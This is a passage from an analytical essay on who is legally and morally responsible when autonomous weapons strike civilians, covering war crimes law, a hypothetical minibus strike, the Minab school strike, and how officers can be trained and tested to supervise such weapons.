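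The analogy fails when applied to the crime itself. A court could ignore the drone's lack of a mind and ask whether the attack would have been criminal if a person had made it deliberately. But this would treat every mistaken strike on civilians as deliberate murder. A commander who should have noticed the drone's fault would then be guilty of a war crime, while one who was just as careless with an artillery piece would not. The choice of weapon does not seem to justify that difference.

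Under Article 22 of the Rome Statute, the definition of a crime also "shall not be extended by analogy". A defendant would argue that Article 28 should be read just as strictly. States that want to punish commanders for using autonomous weapons carelessly would do better to make that a specific offence. Article 28 would still apply wherever a human subordinate, such as the operator, used the weapon to commit a crime.

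### Military offences

Military law can punish carelessness that war crimes law cannot. Under Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, dereliction of duty requires that the accused had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, deliberately or through neglect. An operator who slept through an alert or a maintainer who loaded the wrong software could be guilty without intending harm. American military law also punishes negligent homicide. Automation bias might excuse an operator misled by the display, but it could count as neglect if the operator's training had warned against it.

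Enforcing these offences depends on the force's willingness to prosecute its own people. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew believed they were attacking a building that the Taliban had seized. The US military's investigation found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict, but the head of US Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative or disciplinary penalties, including reprimands and removal from command, but none faced a criminal trial. A careless attack can therefore go largely unpunished even when the aircraft has a human crew.

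### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state is responsible for violations of humanitarian law by its armed forces, and a claimant usually doesn't have to identify a guilty individual. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Dutch government advisory committee, asks whether an attack is still the state's conduct if the operator had too little control over it. The better view is that it is, because an officer authorised the weapon and an operator activated it, both acting for the state.

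The claimant still has to prove a violation, and a mistaken strike is not necessarily one. The state may also have broken its duties long before the attack, for example by skipping the weapons review, but Bo and colleagues point out that other states rarely pursue such failures unless they lead to harm. Most courts will hear a claim against a foreign state only in limited circumstances. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States settled Iran's case in 1996, agreeing to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

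Some families from the same flight also sued the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court threw out the claims because the case arose from combat. A 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, also protects military suppliers from claims about a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

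European law is becoming more favourable to people injured by software. Blycha and colleagues note that under a 2024 EU directive, courts deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. A war victim from outside Europe would first have to persuade a court to apply European law, since courts generally apply the law of the place where the injury happened.

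Criminal charges against engineers are harder still. The most plausible charge is helping to commit a war crime, but under the Rome Statute the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. That purpose is hard to prove against engineers who may have finished their work years before the war began. Boutin thinks prosecuting developers for anything but deliberate wrongdoing would probably make scapegoats of them, and prefers civil claims under national law. Civil claims suit the developers' role better, but *Koohi* suggests that American courts would reject many of them.

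### One minibus, four sets of facts

We assume that the state that launched the drone has joined both the 1977 protocol and the Rome Statute. The six people die in every version, but who is liable depends on the facts.

| What investigators find | War crime | Military offence | State responsibility | Manufacturer's liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator saw civilians and let the attack continue | Operator, probably | Operator | Yes | No |
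| The commander ignored a known fault | Commander, if recklessness is enough | Commander | Yes | Unlikely |
| An unannounced update changed the drone's behaviour | Nobody | Possibly a maintainer | Possibly | Yes in principle |
| Nobody could have foreseen the failure | Nobody | Nobody | Probably not | Possibly, without fault |

Twelve seconds before impact, the operator saw children at the windows on the video and deliberately left a working abort button alone. Activating the drone after seeing them would have been a straightforward war crime, but here the launch was lawful and the wrong was failing to stop the attack afterwards. Bo and colleagues say it is unsettled whether failing to stop an attack counts as committing one, and the states that negotiated the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about omissions. A prosecutor would argue that the operator was carrying out the attack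 until the moment of impact. Even if that argument failed, the operator could face a charge of murder or wilful dereliction under national law. The commander would be guilty under Article 28 if they had failed to act on signs that the operator might do this, or had learned of it and covered it up.

*The commander ignored a known fault.* The commander read a notice warning that the drone often mistook minibuses with luggage racks for troop carriers at night, but still sent it along a road that minibuses used, and it attacked one. This is a war crime if recklessness is enough, as it is on the ICRC's reading of the protocol. The ICC would probably acquit unless the fault occurred so often that an attack on a minibus was practically certain. The commander can't be convicted under Article 28, because the operator didn't know of the fault and so committed no crime. Dereliction of duty is the easiest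 charge to prove. The state is responsible for an attack made without feasible precautions, and the manufacturer can defend itself by producing its warning.

*An update changed the drone's behaviour.* The manufacturer described an update as a minor repair, but it also lowered the score a target needed before the drone would attack it. The commander and operator relied on test results for the old version. They did nothing wrong unless their instructions told them to check the version number. A maintainer who knew about the change and didn't report it could be guilty of dereliction. The company has a weak defence under *Boyle*, because the drone no longer met the approved specifications, but an American court might still reject the families' claim because the deaths occurred in combat. The force could sue the company for breach of contract, but that wouldn't compensate the families. The state's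 legal position depends largely on whether it had a reasonable system for catching such changes, and it is at fault if it let companies alter its weapons without testing the result.

*Nobody could have foreseen the failure.* The testers had tried the drone at night on many kinds of minibus, the commander had kept to the tested conditions, and the operator had watched the video carefully. But an unusual combination of wet paint and headlights made a minibus look like a troop carrier, and both the software and the operator misidentified it. No individual committed a crime, and the state probably broke no rule if it took every feasible precaution. It could still pay the families voluntarily, as armed forces sometimes do. Some countries hold manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but the families would have to overcome the special protections for military equipment.

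Investigators could not tell these versions apart without the video, the fault notice and the update history, so a force that kept no records could present any of them as the unforeseeable accident.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People are normally responsible for a machine because they control what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict or control. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of their actions.

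In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Blaming the programmers would be unfair if they had warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly. Blaming the commander would also be unfair, because the commander did not make the choice. The machine did, but nobody can punish it because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for adults to control fully but are not responsible for what they do. He concludes that using autonomous weapons is unethical.

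The most direct reply is that the fault lies in the decision to deploy the weapon. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that politicians and commanders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable are morally responsible for the unjust harm it does. Blycha and colleagues make a similar point about negligence law, under which a defendant can be liable if only the general kind of harm was foreseeable. One of their examples is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workmen left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in and was burned in an unforeseeable explosion. The workmen's employer was still liable, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children play.

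By that reasoning, a force that knows its recognisers sometimes mistake civilian vehicles for military ones cannot excuse an attack just because wet paint had never caused the mistake before. It must show that it took precautions in proportion to the risk. This makes unforeseeable failures much rarer than Sparrow suggests, but it does not eliminate them. The commander in the fourth version took a small and reasonable risk, and the deaths were nobody's fault. The same could happen with an artillery shell that had a hidden defect, and few people think shells are unethical for that reason. Sparrow would answer that a shell doesn't select its target, but that difference probably matters little to the families of the dead.

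Sometimes the fault is real but divided among many people. Suppose the designers set the threshold slightly low, the testers tried few minibuses, the reviewer missed this, the staff underestimated the traffic, and the operator was tired. The attack would not have happened if any one of them had done better, yet none was careless enough for a court to convict. Miller would say they share a collective responsibility, by which he means that the individuals are jointly responsible, not that the organisation is separately guilty.

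The view that everyone who contributed to an unlawful strike shares responsibility for it is morally persuasive but of little use to prosecutors, because a court cannot convict each person of a fraction of a crime. State responsibility fits such cases better, since it covers the combined failures of everyone acting for the state. The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further with "war torts", which would require states to compensate victims of serious violations even when nobody has committed a crime. Compensation would not satisfy people who think a wrongful death calls for punishment, but it would prevent a force from escaping all liability by dividing the work among enough people. It would also reduce the temptation to blame the operator for everything.

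### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), an article in The Intercept, gave a figure of at least 175 and reported that a Pentagon inquiry had traced the attack to an American "targeting error".

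Investigators interviewed service members who had taken part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the results (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

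Most public information about AI's part in the Minab strike comes from anonymous sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the internal review. They said military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site. Maven, the American decision-support system, then included it among the recommended targets, and some staff trusted the recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not examine the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

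If this account is right, Maven may have contributed little to an old mistake, because an analyst working from the same records could have picked the same building. The software might have mattered more by speeding up the work. The sources said that compiling lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours, which may have left less time for somebody to notice a playground. Nobody outside the inquiry can tell which explanation is right without seeing the records Maven used and what it displayed, and knowing how long each person looked at the display.

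The UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. That standard is lower than the proof required in a criminal court. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that the missiles had not been meant for a nearby Revolutionary Guard compound and gone astray, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report. The White House rejected the mission's report.

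Even if the missiles hit the building the planners chose, that does not show what the planners thought it was. According to news reports, the mission named two different crimes. EconoTimes reports that it accused the United States of making a civilian object the target of an attack. A person who sincerely believed the school was a barracks would have a good defence to that charge. The Associated Press quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks, for which the main evidence might be that nobody checked. A prosecutor would then need to know who had reason to doubt the records, and whether that person was reckless or only careless.

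An international court is unlikely to establish soon who is answerable for the strike on the school. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The Pentagon's unpublished findings presumably contain what the people who approved the targets saw and why they believed it. If an autonomous weapon had selected the school, investigators would have had to rely on whatever its logs contained.

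## Teaching officers to supervise weapons they cannot inspect

After an unlawful strike, investigators will ask what the commander and the operator knew about the weapon. Neither is likely to have read its software, and reading it would not have helped much, because a trained target-recognition system contains no written rule for telling a tank from a tractor. Officers have to learn to judge such a weapon from its test results, its behaviour and the place where they plan to use it.

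### What an officer must be able to do

An officer who will never see inside the vehicle-recognising drone can still learn to do the following:

1. State the drone's tested limits, including what nobody tested. "Daylight, dry roads, open farmland" is half an answer, and "never in snow" is the other half.
2. Question a test report. How many trials were there, with which vehicles, at what threshold and on which software version?
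3. Set restrictions and justify each one. "No closer than two kilometres to a house" needs a reason that a sceptical superior would accept.
4. Notice odd behaviour, such as twice the usual number of alerts on a quiet road.
5. Abort without waiting for certainty.
6. Refuse a mission that exceeds the limits, and report faults even when they harmed nobody.

Refusing an order is probably the hardest skill to teach, because armies spend years training people to obey. An officer must refuse a plainly unlawful order, but an order to use a weapon in conditions where it hasn't been tested may well be lawful. In that case, a lieutenant can usually name the limit that the order exceeds, suggest a change, and ask the superior to put the decision in writing.

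More senior officers have more freedom. Britain's Brimstone missile gives them a good precedent. The Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative news organisation, reports that Brimstone could select enemy vehicles by itself after a jet released it. Royal Air Force commanders in Iraq, under pressure over civilian deaths, chose not to use it. The air force spent a year adding a mode in which pilots pick the targets. In 2011 two jets over Libya fired 22 Brimstones in autonomous mode at eight military vehicles that had been shelling a desert town, and observers saw seven of the vehicles burning. The commanders could tell the crowded war in Iraq from a convoy in the Libyan desert without inspecting the missile's code.

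People in different jobs need different parts of this training.

| Role | Most needs to learn | Can mostly leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Cadet | How thresholds, error rates and tested conditions work in any weapon | The controls of a particular model, which may be obsolete by graduation |
| Operator | The signs of trouble in one version of one weapon, and how to abort by habit | The weapons review |
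| Commander | Whether the evidence covers this mission, what limits to set, when to refuse | The design of the network |
| Planner | Which decisions headquarters should keep, and how to write orders that a machine will not misapply | Supervision from second to second |
| Legal adviser | What a test result proves, and whether a unit can really check the conditions that the review imposed | Operating the weapon |

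Wood and Rebera note that senior commanders may decide to issue an opaque system based on a general understanding of it, while leaders in the unit know which of their people can handle it. A course for senior commanders can therefore spend little time on the controls, but it should teach them how to find out whether units are ready to use the system.

### What states have promised to teach

States that have joined the 1977 protocol must teach the law of armed conflict to their forces and make legal advisers available to commanders, but no treaty requires them to teach how autonomous weapons go wrong.

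The United States presented a declaration on military AI in The Hague in February 2023. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI systems to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations, judge each use in context and guard against automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023).

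The Geneva experts' draft of December 2025, the CCW GGE LAWS text, has a similar passage, which says that states "must" ensure individual accountability but only "should" provide understandable displays, written guidance and training. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the passage and urged states to make it part of a binding instrument. As ABC News reported, the November 2026 conference ended without a commitment to binding rules, so each armed force still decides how much to teach. Neither text sets a syllabus or a minimum number of hours, so a force could claim to have met both by showing officers slides for one afternoon.

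Most detailed public accounts of such teaching are American. Outside the United States, the International Institute of Humanitarian Law in Sanremo, Italy, has taught the law of armed conflict to officers from many countries since the 1970s. Officers who know that law still have to learn how it applies to a particular weapon's errors. Instructors at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, have used balloons to try to teach this.

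### Robots and balloons at West Point

In 2019, a reporter from the Center for Public Integrity watched second-year cadets in a basement at West Point program a robot tank about as tall as a drinks can. The tank had a tiny camera and a metal spear, and was meant to burst balloons of the colours that stood for enemy fighters and spare the ones that stood for civilians. Some cadets worried that a draught from the air conditioning would push a civilian balloon onto the spear, so they made the tank turn right round whenever it detected one, and it lost its chance to burst enemy balloons. Others made it so aggressive that it burst civilian balloons as well. They then adjusted their programs and tried again.

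*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2019), from the West Point Association of Graduates, reports that the exercise ended a three-week unit in a philosophy course, after cadets had spent several lessons learning to program the robots. About 100 cadets had taken part by the time the Center for Public Integrity published its account. Major Scott Parsons, who taught the cadets ethics, told the Center's reporter that some of them "program too much ethics in there" and kill nobody. He wanted the cadets to think hard about whom they should and should not kill.

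Setting the recognition threshold forces cadets to choose between missing balloons that represent fighters and bursting ones that represent civilians, so they learn that it is more than a technical detail. In other ways the exercise is too easy. The cadets write the program themselves, so they know its rules, but a platoon leader using a purchased drone will not. Colour makes it easy to tell fighters from civilians, and the exercise does not include surrender. The cadets also hear at once when a balloon bursts, whereas nobody may learn what a munition hit 80 kilometres away. Instructors could make the exercise harder by having teams swap robots. Each team would receive another team's robot and a one-page test report, and would have to decide where in the arena to release it.

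In *How Robots and Autonomous Weapon Systems are Changing the Norms and Laws* (2019), Korpela, Larkin and colleagues also describe giving their cadets the argument that unrestrained adversaries compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons. They asked cadets to be reluctant to take people out of the loop, but to consider it if the country faced annihilation. Future officers should hear that argument, and they should also hear from a commander who turned such a weapon down, since they may one day have to do the same. Some cadets were already wary. One, Cameron Thompson, told the Center for Public Integrity's reporter that the robot was very good at its job but "still a liability".

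### TEELAWS and its ethics score

West Point is now testing software with a similar purpose in a philosophy course. Three final-year cadets, Boston Graf, Maksymilian Olszowka and Elizabeth Bardales, developed the software, called Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (TEELAWS), with the company Perceptronics Solutions (Bartelt, 2026, *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). Graf hopes that every new Army officer will eventually use it.

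The cadets began with the American requirement for appropriate human judgement and asked what a commander needs in order to exercise it. They settled on four aspects of moral agency: understanding, appreciation, choice and reasoning. *Understanding* covers the weapon's capabilities and limitations and the facts of the scenario. Users practise *choice* in tactical decision games, and *reasoning* in the reflection and coaching that follow. Bartelt does not explain *appreciation*, but doctors, who use the same four terms to assess whether a patient can consent to treatment, take it to mean recognising that the facts apply to one's own case. For example, a commander may understand that the drone confuses tractors with tanks but fail to appreciate that, because it is harvest time, there may be tractors on the road ahead.

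In the games, users split a task into subtasks and record in a "tension table" who will do each one. Graf's example of a task is an ambush. A table for it might look like this, with invented entries:

| Subtask | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the road | Weapon | It does not tire, and testers tried it on roads like this |
| Decide whether a vehicle is military | Weapon, then a soldier with binoculars | It sometimes takes tractors for armoured vehicles |
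| Decide when to open fire | Commander | The choice depends on things that no sensor detects |
| Notice an attempt to surrender | Soldier | Nobody has tested the weapon on this |
| Call a ceasefire | Anyone | Waiting for one person could cost lives |

An order to "use the drone for the ambush" would have settled all five without anybody thinking about them.

TEELAWS then gives each course of action an "ethical score", which is the model's confidence that the action complies with the law of armed conflict. The model is Bayesian, meaning it revises probabilities as evidence arrives. Bartelt does not give its formula, but a made-up example shows how the score could work. Suppose the designers put the chance that an ambush is lawful at 90% if there are no civilians on the road and 30% if there are. If they put the chance that there are no civilians at 80%, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3,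 or 78%.

A scout then reports seeing no civilians. If scouts send that report 90% of the time when there are no civilians on the road and 40% of the time when there are some, the chance that the road has none rises to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. The score rises to 84%.

The software also identifies the factors that affect the score most and focuses its coaching on them. In the invented model, the score would be 90% if the road were certainly free of civilians and 30% if it certainly were not. If changing the hour of the ambush moved the score by only two points, the cadet should spend the remaining time finding out whether there are civilians on the road.

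That ranking of factors is probably more useful to a cadet than the score. The 84% score combines a scout's report with the designers' opinions about the law, and a cadet cannot see how much comes from each. It measures confidence that the plan is lawful, so plans that might kill one farmer or a busload of people could both score 84%. Averaging can also hide an absolute prohibition. No military advantage makes it lawful to attack civilians deliberately, so a model that added up marks for each legal principle would need a separate rule to fail any plan to do so.

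The name is misleading too, because a lawful attack is not always ethical. Wood and Rebera mention "naked soldier" cases, in which an enemy is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The law allows the attack, but some soldiers have held their fire. A cadet who never hesitated in such cases would lose no points on a score for legal compliance.

It is also a little odd to warn cadets about relying on machines and then have a machine mark their work. People who see a number before making their own judgement tend to stay close to it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, calls this anchoring effect large and robust, and notes that it occurs in courtrooms as well as laboratories. Cadets should therefore write down their own judgement before they see the score, and then challenge the score. Major Grace Ryan, the team's adviser, describes using the coaching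 as material for class discussion, which is safer than using the score as a grade.

Graf argues that the ethical decision is usually the best tactical one too. That may be true, but cadets most need practice with the exceptions, such as guns shelling a vital bridge from beside a school.

### Hurley's proposals for air force planners

*Preparing USAF Operational Planners For The Ethical Fielding Of Tactical AI Technologies* (Hurley, 2026) is about the planners who write the orders before aircraft take off. Hurley, a US Air Force major and F-15 instructor pilot, uses the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies with crewed fighters, as his main example. He would let the drone help identify an aircraft but leave the decision to fire to a person. Drones used this way would not be autonomous under the American test, but planners could divide decisions about autonomous weapons on the same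 principle.

Under Hurley's scheme, headquarters keeps any decision whose effects reach beyond the immediate fight, such as changing the time of a strike, accepting a higher risk of losses, or sending signals that could reveal where the force is. Pilots make the decisions that affect only the fight. Planners have to learn to write orders without gaps or contradictions, because a drone, unlike a human wingman, cannot work out what a vague order was supposed to mean. Before they delegate a task, they should consider how complex the system is, how well operators understand it, and what the mission conditions demand.

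Hurley wants drones to be able to override a pilot's attempt to change a strike time that planners have fixed. This proposal needs an exception, because the pilot may want a delay when a bus has just stopped beside the target. A command to abort should always take priority over the timetable, and planners should practise writing that into their orders.

Hurley also objects to training mainly in simulators. Air Force officials have said that training with these drones would be virtual, so that the aircraft fly less and cost less to maintain. Hurley considers simulators necessary but insufficient, because real flights bring weather, faults and behaviour that nobody programmed. He wants operators to practise using exactly the authority they will have in combat. For example, if a drone loses track of its target, the operator might have to confirm it has found the same aircraft again before letting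 it continue.

Operators may never see a rare failure during live flying. Suppose a recogniser would wrongly attack 0.5% of civilian vehicles, and an operator watches it assess 20 such vehicles in each of ten exercises. The chance of seeing no mistakes is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. An instructor can stage that mistake in a simulator on the first morning of training. Operators need both kinds of practice, and a force that can afford few flights should use them for places and weather that its simulator reproduces poorly.

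Hurley does not think training can make up for poor engineering. He compares the operator of a badly designed system to a baseball batter who starts with two strikes.

### Literacy, drill or judgement

The balloon exercise is based on the belief that technical literacy helps officers supervise these weapons. Someone who has tuned a recogniser knows roughly why it might fail in snow and what to ask the manufacturer. But the details go out of date quickly, and few officers will learn enough to find a fault the developers missed.

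Hurley puts more weight on practised procedure. Drill works in the last seconds before a strike, when nobody has time to think about training data. But somebody has to foresee the situation being drilled, and an operator who has rehearsed "abort if there are people on foot" may hesitate over people in a boat.

Wood and Rebera accept the need for technical knowledge and rules but argue that people also need practical judgement, a concept they take from Aristotle's account of virtue. Every rule has exceptions, and no further rule can identify them all. If one could, engineers would program it into the weapon. A person of good character and long experience notices what matters in a situation, even without looking for it, and acquires this ability through habit more than instruction. Wood and Rebera think officers can also apply this ability to the machine. An operator would "get to know" an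 opaque system much as a handler does an animal, by learning the small signs that it is close to its limits.

Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a resource that runs out. In their example, a commander can cope with an enemy massing forces but would be overwhelmed if a second front opened. She should use an opaque system only if she would otherwise exhaust the judgement she needs for later decisions, and only after considering simpler systems and her own subordinates. Even then she might delegate a narrow task, such as shooting down incoming missiles. Wood and Rebera imagine her judgement as a meter that runs from 100 to 0, and argue that if she delegated tasks and ends the day well above zero, she has delegated too much.

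The default is sensible, but the meter is a bad guide. A commander who plans to finish near zero has nothing left if the fighting continues past midnight, and exhausted people judge their own exhaustion poorly. Commanders should keep a reserve, as pilots do when they plan to land with fuel in the tanks.

Wood and Rebera would also have superiors keep opaque weapons away from officers who lack the character to use them well. But superiors may misjudge who those officers are. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet he remained just as confident in them. A superior who has worked with an officer for a year has much more evidence, but should still want to see how that officer performs in a simulator.

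### Can anyone develop an intuition for a retrained weapon?

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein studied people whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is the recognition of patterns stored in memory. It develops only where the environment is regular enough to provide reliable cues and people get long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in newborn intensive care units could detect infections before blood tests did because the infections had early signs and the nurses had seen many cases, whereas stock pickers have no such signs to learn. Confidence is not good evidence of skill in either group.

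Kahneman and Klein describe warfare, like poker, as uncertain but regular, which is a reason to respect an experienced commander's sense of a battle but not to trust the same commander's hunches about a neural network. People who are expert in one part of their job often feel just as sure about parts where they have no skill, a pattern Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise.

If a weapon is retrained often, operators may not have time to learn what mistakes it tends to make. Suppose an operator sees 50 classifications a day, 2% of them are wrong, and the operator learns afterwards which ones. If the manufacturer issues a new version after 20 working days, the operator has seen 20 mistakes, perhaps enough to learn that the weapon often misclassifies tractors. The new version may look the same but make different mistakes. Better accuracy makes the learning harder, because at an error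 rate of 0.2% the operator would see only two mistakes before the change.

In combat, the operator may not find out which classifications were wrong, and misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, did not wash his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, if a unit records everyone its drone kills as a fighter, its records will never show that the drone mistook a civilian for one.

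Wood and Rebera could best reply that supervising a weapon seldom requires an intuition about its network. More often, the officer has to notice that something in the situation is wrong, such as a road that is busier than the briefing suggested or a drone circling a school. Software updates do not change what a school looks like, so the officer does not have to relearn how to recognise one. Kahneman and Klein think genuine experts are good at recognising when a case fits no familiar pattern, even though people are bad at telling which of their own hunches are sound.

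Wood and Rebera's default is that inexperienced users should delay using a system until they know it better, which also offers some protection against an unfamiliar version. Applied strictly, this would take a weapon out of use after every major update. The force could shorten the wait by creating the regular conditions and feedback that war does not provide. It might keep each version in service for six months and let operators practise on several hundred recorded cases with known answers, including many for which the old and new versions give different results.

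An officer supervising a weapon that hunts for targets should be free to abort or refuse an attack because of unease alone, since a false alarm usually means only a missed target. The officer should not go beyond the weapon's tested limits just because they feel confident. A crew defending its ship against missiles cannot hold fire so freely, and has to rely more on limits agreed beforehand.

### A sample course

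This illustrative 40-hour course is for a class of 16 junior officers who already know the basic law. The hours are rough guesses.

| Session | Exercise | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who answers for an attack | Groups work through the four versions of the minibus strike and list what each person knew | 3 |
| 2. Reading a test report | Pairs receive a report of 30 clean trials that never mentions snow, and write the questions they would send back | 5 |
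| 3. Thresholds and errors | Teams tune a balloon robot, then swap and set limits for one they did not program | 6 |
| 4. Authorising a mission | Students decide on the two requests to attack guns near a village, and defend every limit they set | 6 |
| 5. Supervising and aborting | Each student handles simulated alerts, including some from a recogniser that has secretly changed | 9 |
| 6. Field exercise | Students supervise real drones without warheads over roads with staged traffic | 6 |
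| 7. Refusing and reporting | An instructor plays a colonel who wants the weapon launched in untested conditions | 3 |
| 8. After a wrongful strike | Students reconstruct an attack from its logs and discuss its effect on the operator | 2 |

The robot exercise comes before the village exercise because students are likely to set more careful limits once their own robot has burst the wrong balloon. Session 4 includes Klein's "premortem", in which the team describes its plan, then imagines that it has ended in disaster. Everyone spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and the instructor collects them from each person in turn. People find more faults in a plan when they assume it has failed, and the premortem lets a lieutenant raise a doubt without seeming disloyal.

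In session 5, students at first learn the right answer after every alert, but later they don't. In the last run, 5% of the first 100 alerts are wrong. Then the instructors load a worse version without telling anyone, and 25% of the next 100 are wrong. A student passes by stopping the mission and reporting that something has changed, even without knowing what. In session 7, a student passes by naming the limit that the colonel's order exceeds, offering an alternative and asking for a written decision.

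Session 8 covers the operator's own reaction because Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* that operators may feel responsible for whatever an autonomous weapon does, much as commanders feel responsible for their troops. Some other writers expect these weapons to spare soldiers the guilt of killing. Alexander's argument is theoretical so far, but warning operators beforehand takes little effort.

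Planners could spend most of the simulator time writing orders instead, which another team's drone would follow exactly as written. Legal advisers could skip the field exercise and spend longer on test reports. Operators would need further training on their own weapon, and a refresher whenever its software changed. If the refresher took three hours and the manufacturer issued a new version every month, each operator would need 36 hours a year, nearly as long as the whole course. A force that cannot spare that time should accept fewer new versions.

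## Measuring whether the training works

An officer who has finished a course on supervising autonomous weapons may still approve a bad target or reject a good one. To measure how often this happens, examiners need to run a test in which the machine is sometimes wrong and count the two mistakes separately, because a course can reduce one while increasing the other. Experiments on soldiers have so far come close to such a test, although most use advisory software rather than a weapon that fires unless someone stops it.

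### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. It worked as follows:

1. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings, the wing tips and the tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback.
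2. In each of ten scored rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The last five rounds were harder.
3. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training.
4. They kept their first answer or changed it. In about one round in nine, no advice came and the first answer stood.

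The researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right, so anyone who always followed the advice would have been right about half the time.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation less than half as often as the public did. The cadets switched in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516) and the public in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the advice was right. If we count only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates are 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

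The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful because the total number of rounds seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, we would expect about 524 rounds with advice of any kind, which is close to the reported total of 516. About 258 of the 516 would have had correct advice, so the reported rate implies that cadets rejected it in 229 of those 258 rounds, or 89%. It is more likely that in most of those 229 rounds the cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

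Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). These figures come from the paper's comparison of the different kinds of advice, which puts the overall switching rates at 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The paper's summary tables put them at 14% and 23% of the rounds with advice, and the researchers do not explain the discrepancy. The near-doubling among cadets is therefore a safer finding than the rates themselves.

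Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with a system's accuracy. But in this experiment the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one, so the cadets were responding to the description. Officers should rely more on a well-tested system, but a manufacturer can write a flattering description of a poor weapon. A stricter experiment would make the tested adviser more accurate and then sometimes swap the descriptions to see whether participants noticed.

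### Why the cadets may have done better

The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching helped, but say they cannot prove it, because they did not measure training and the two groups differed in many other ways. West Point selects its cadets, and the cadets have chosen a military career. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, but these are a rough measure of skill because they are based on only five pictures.

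The three years between the surveys also matter, because chatbots became everyday tools in that time and by 2025 many cadets had probably seen one give a confident wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is right, but the experiment measured how people treat an AI's advice, and experience with chatbots could easily change that.

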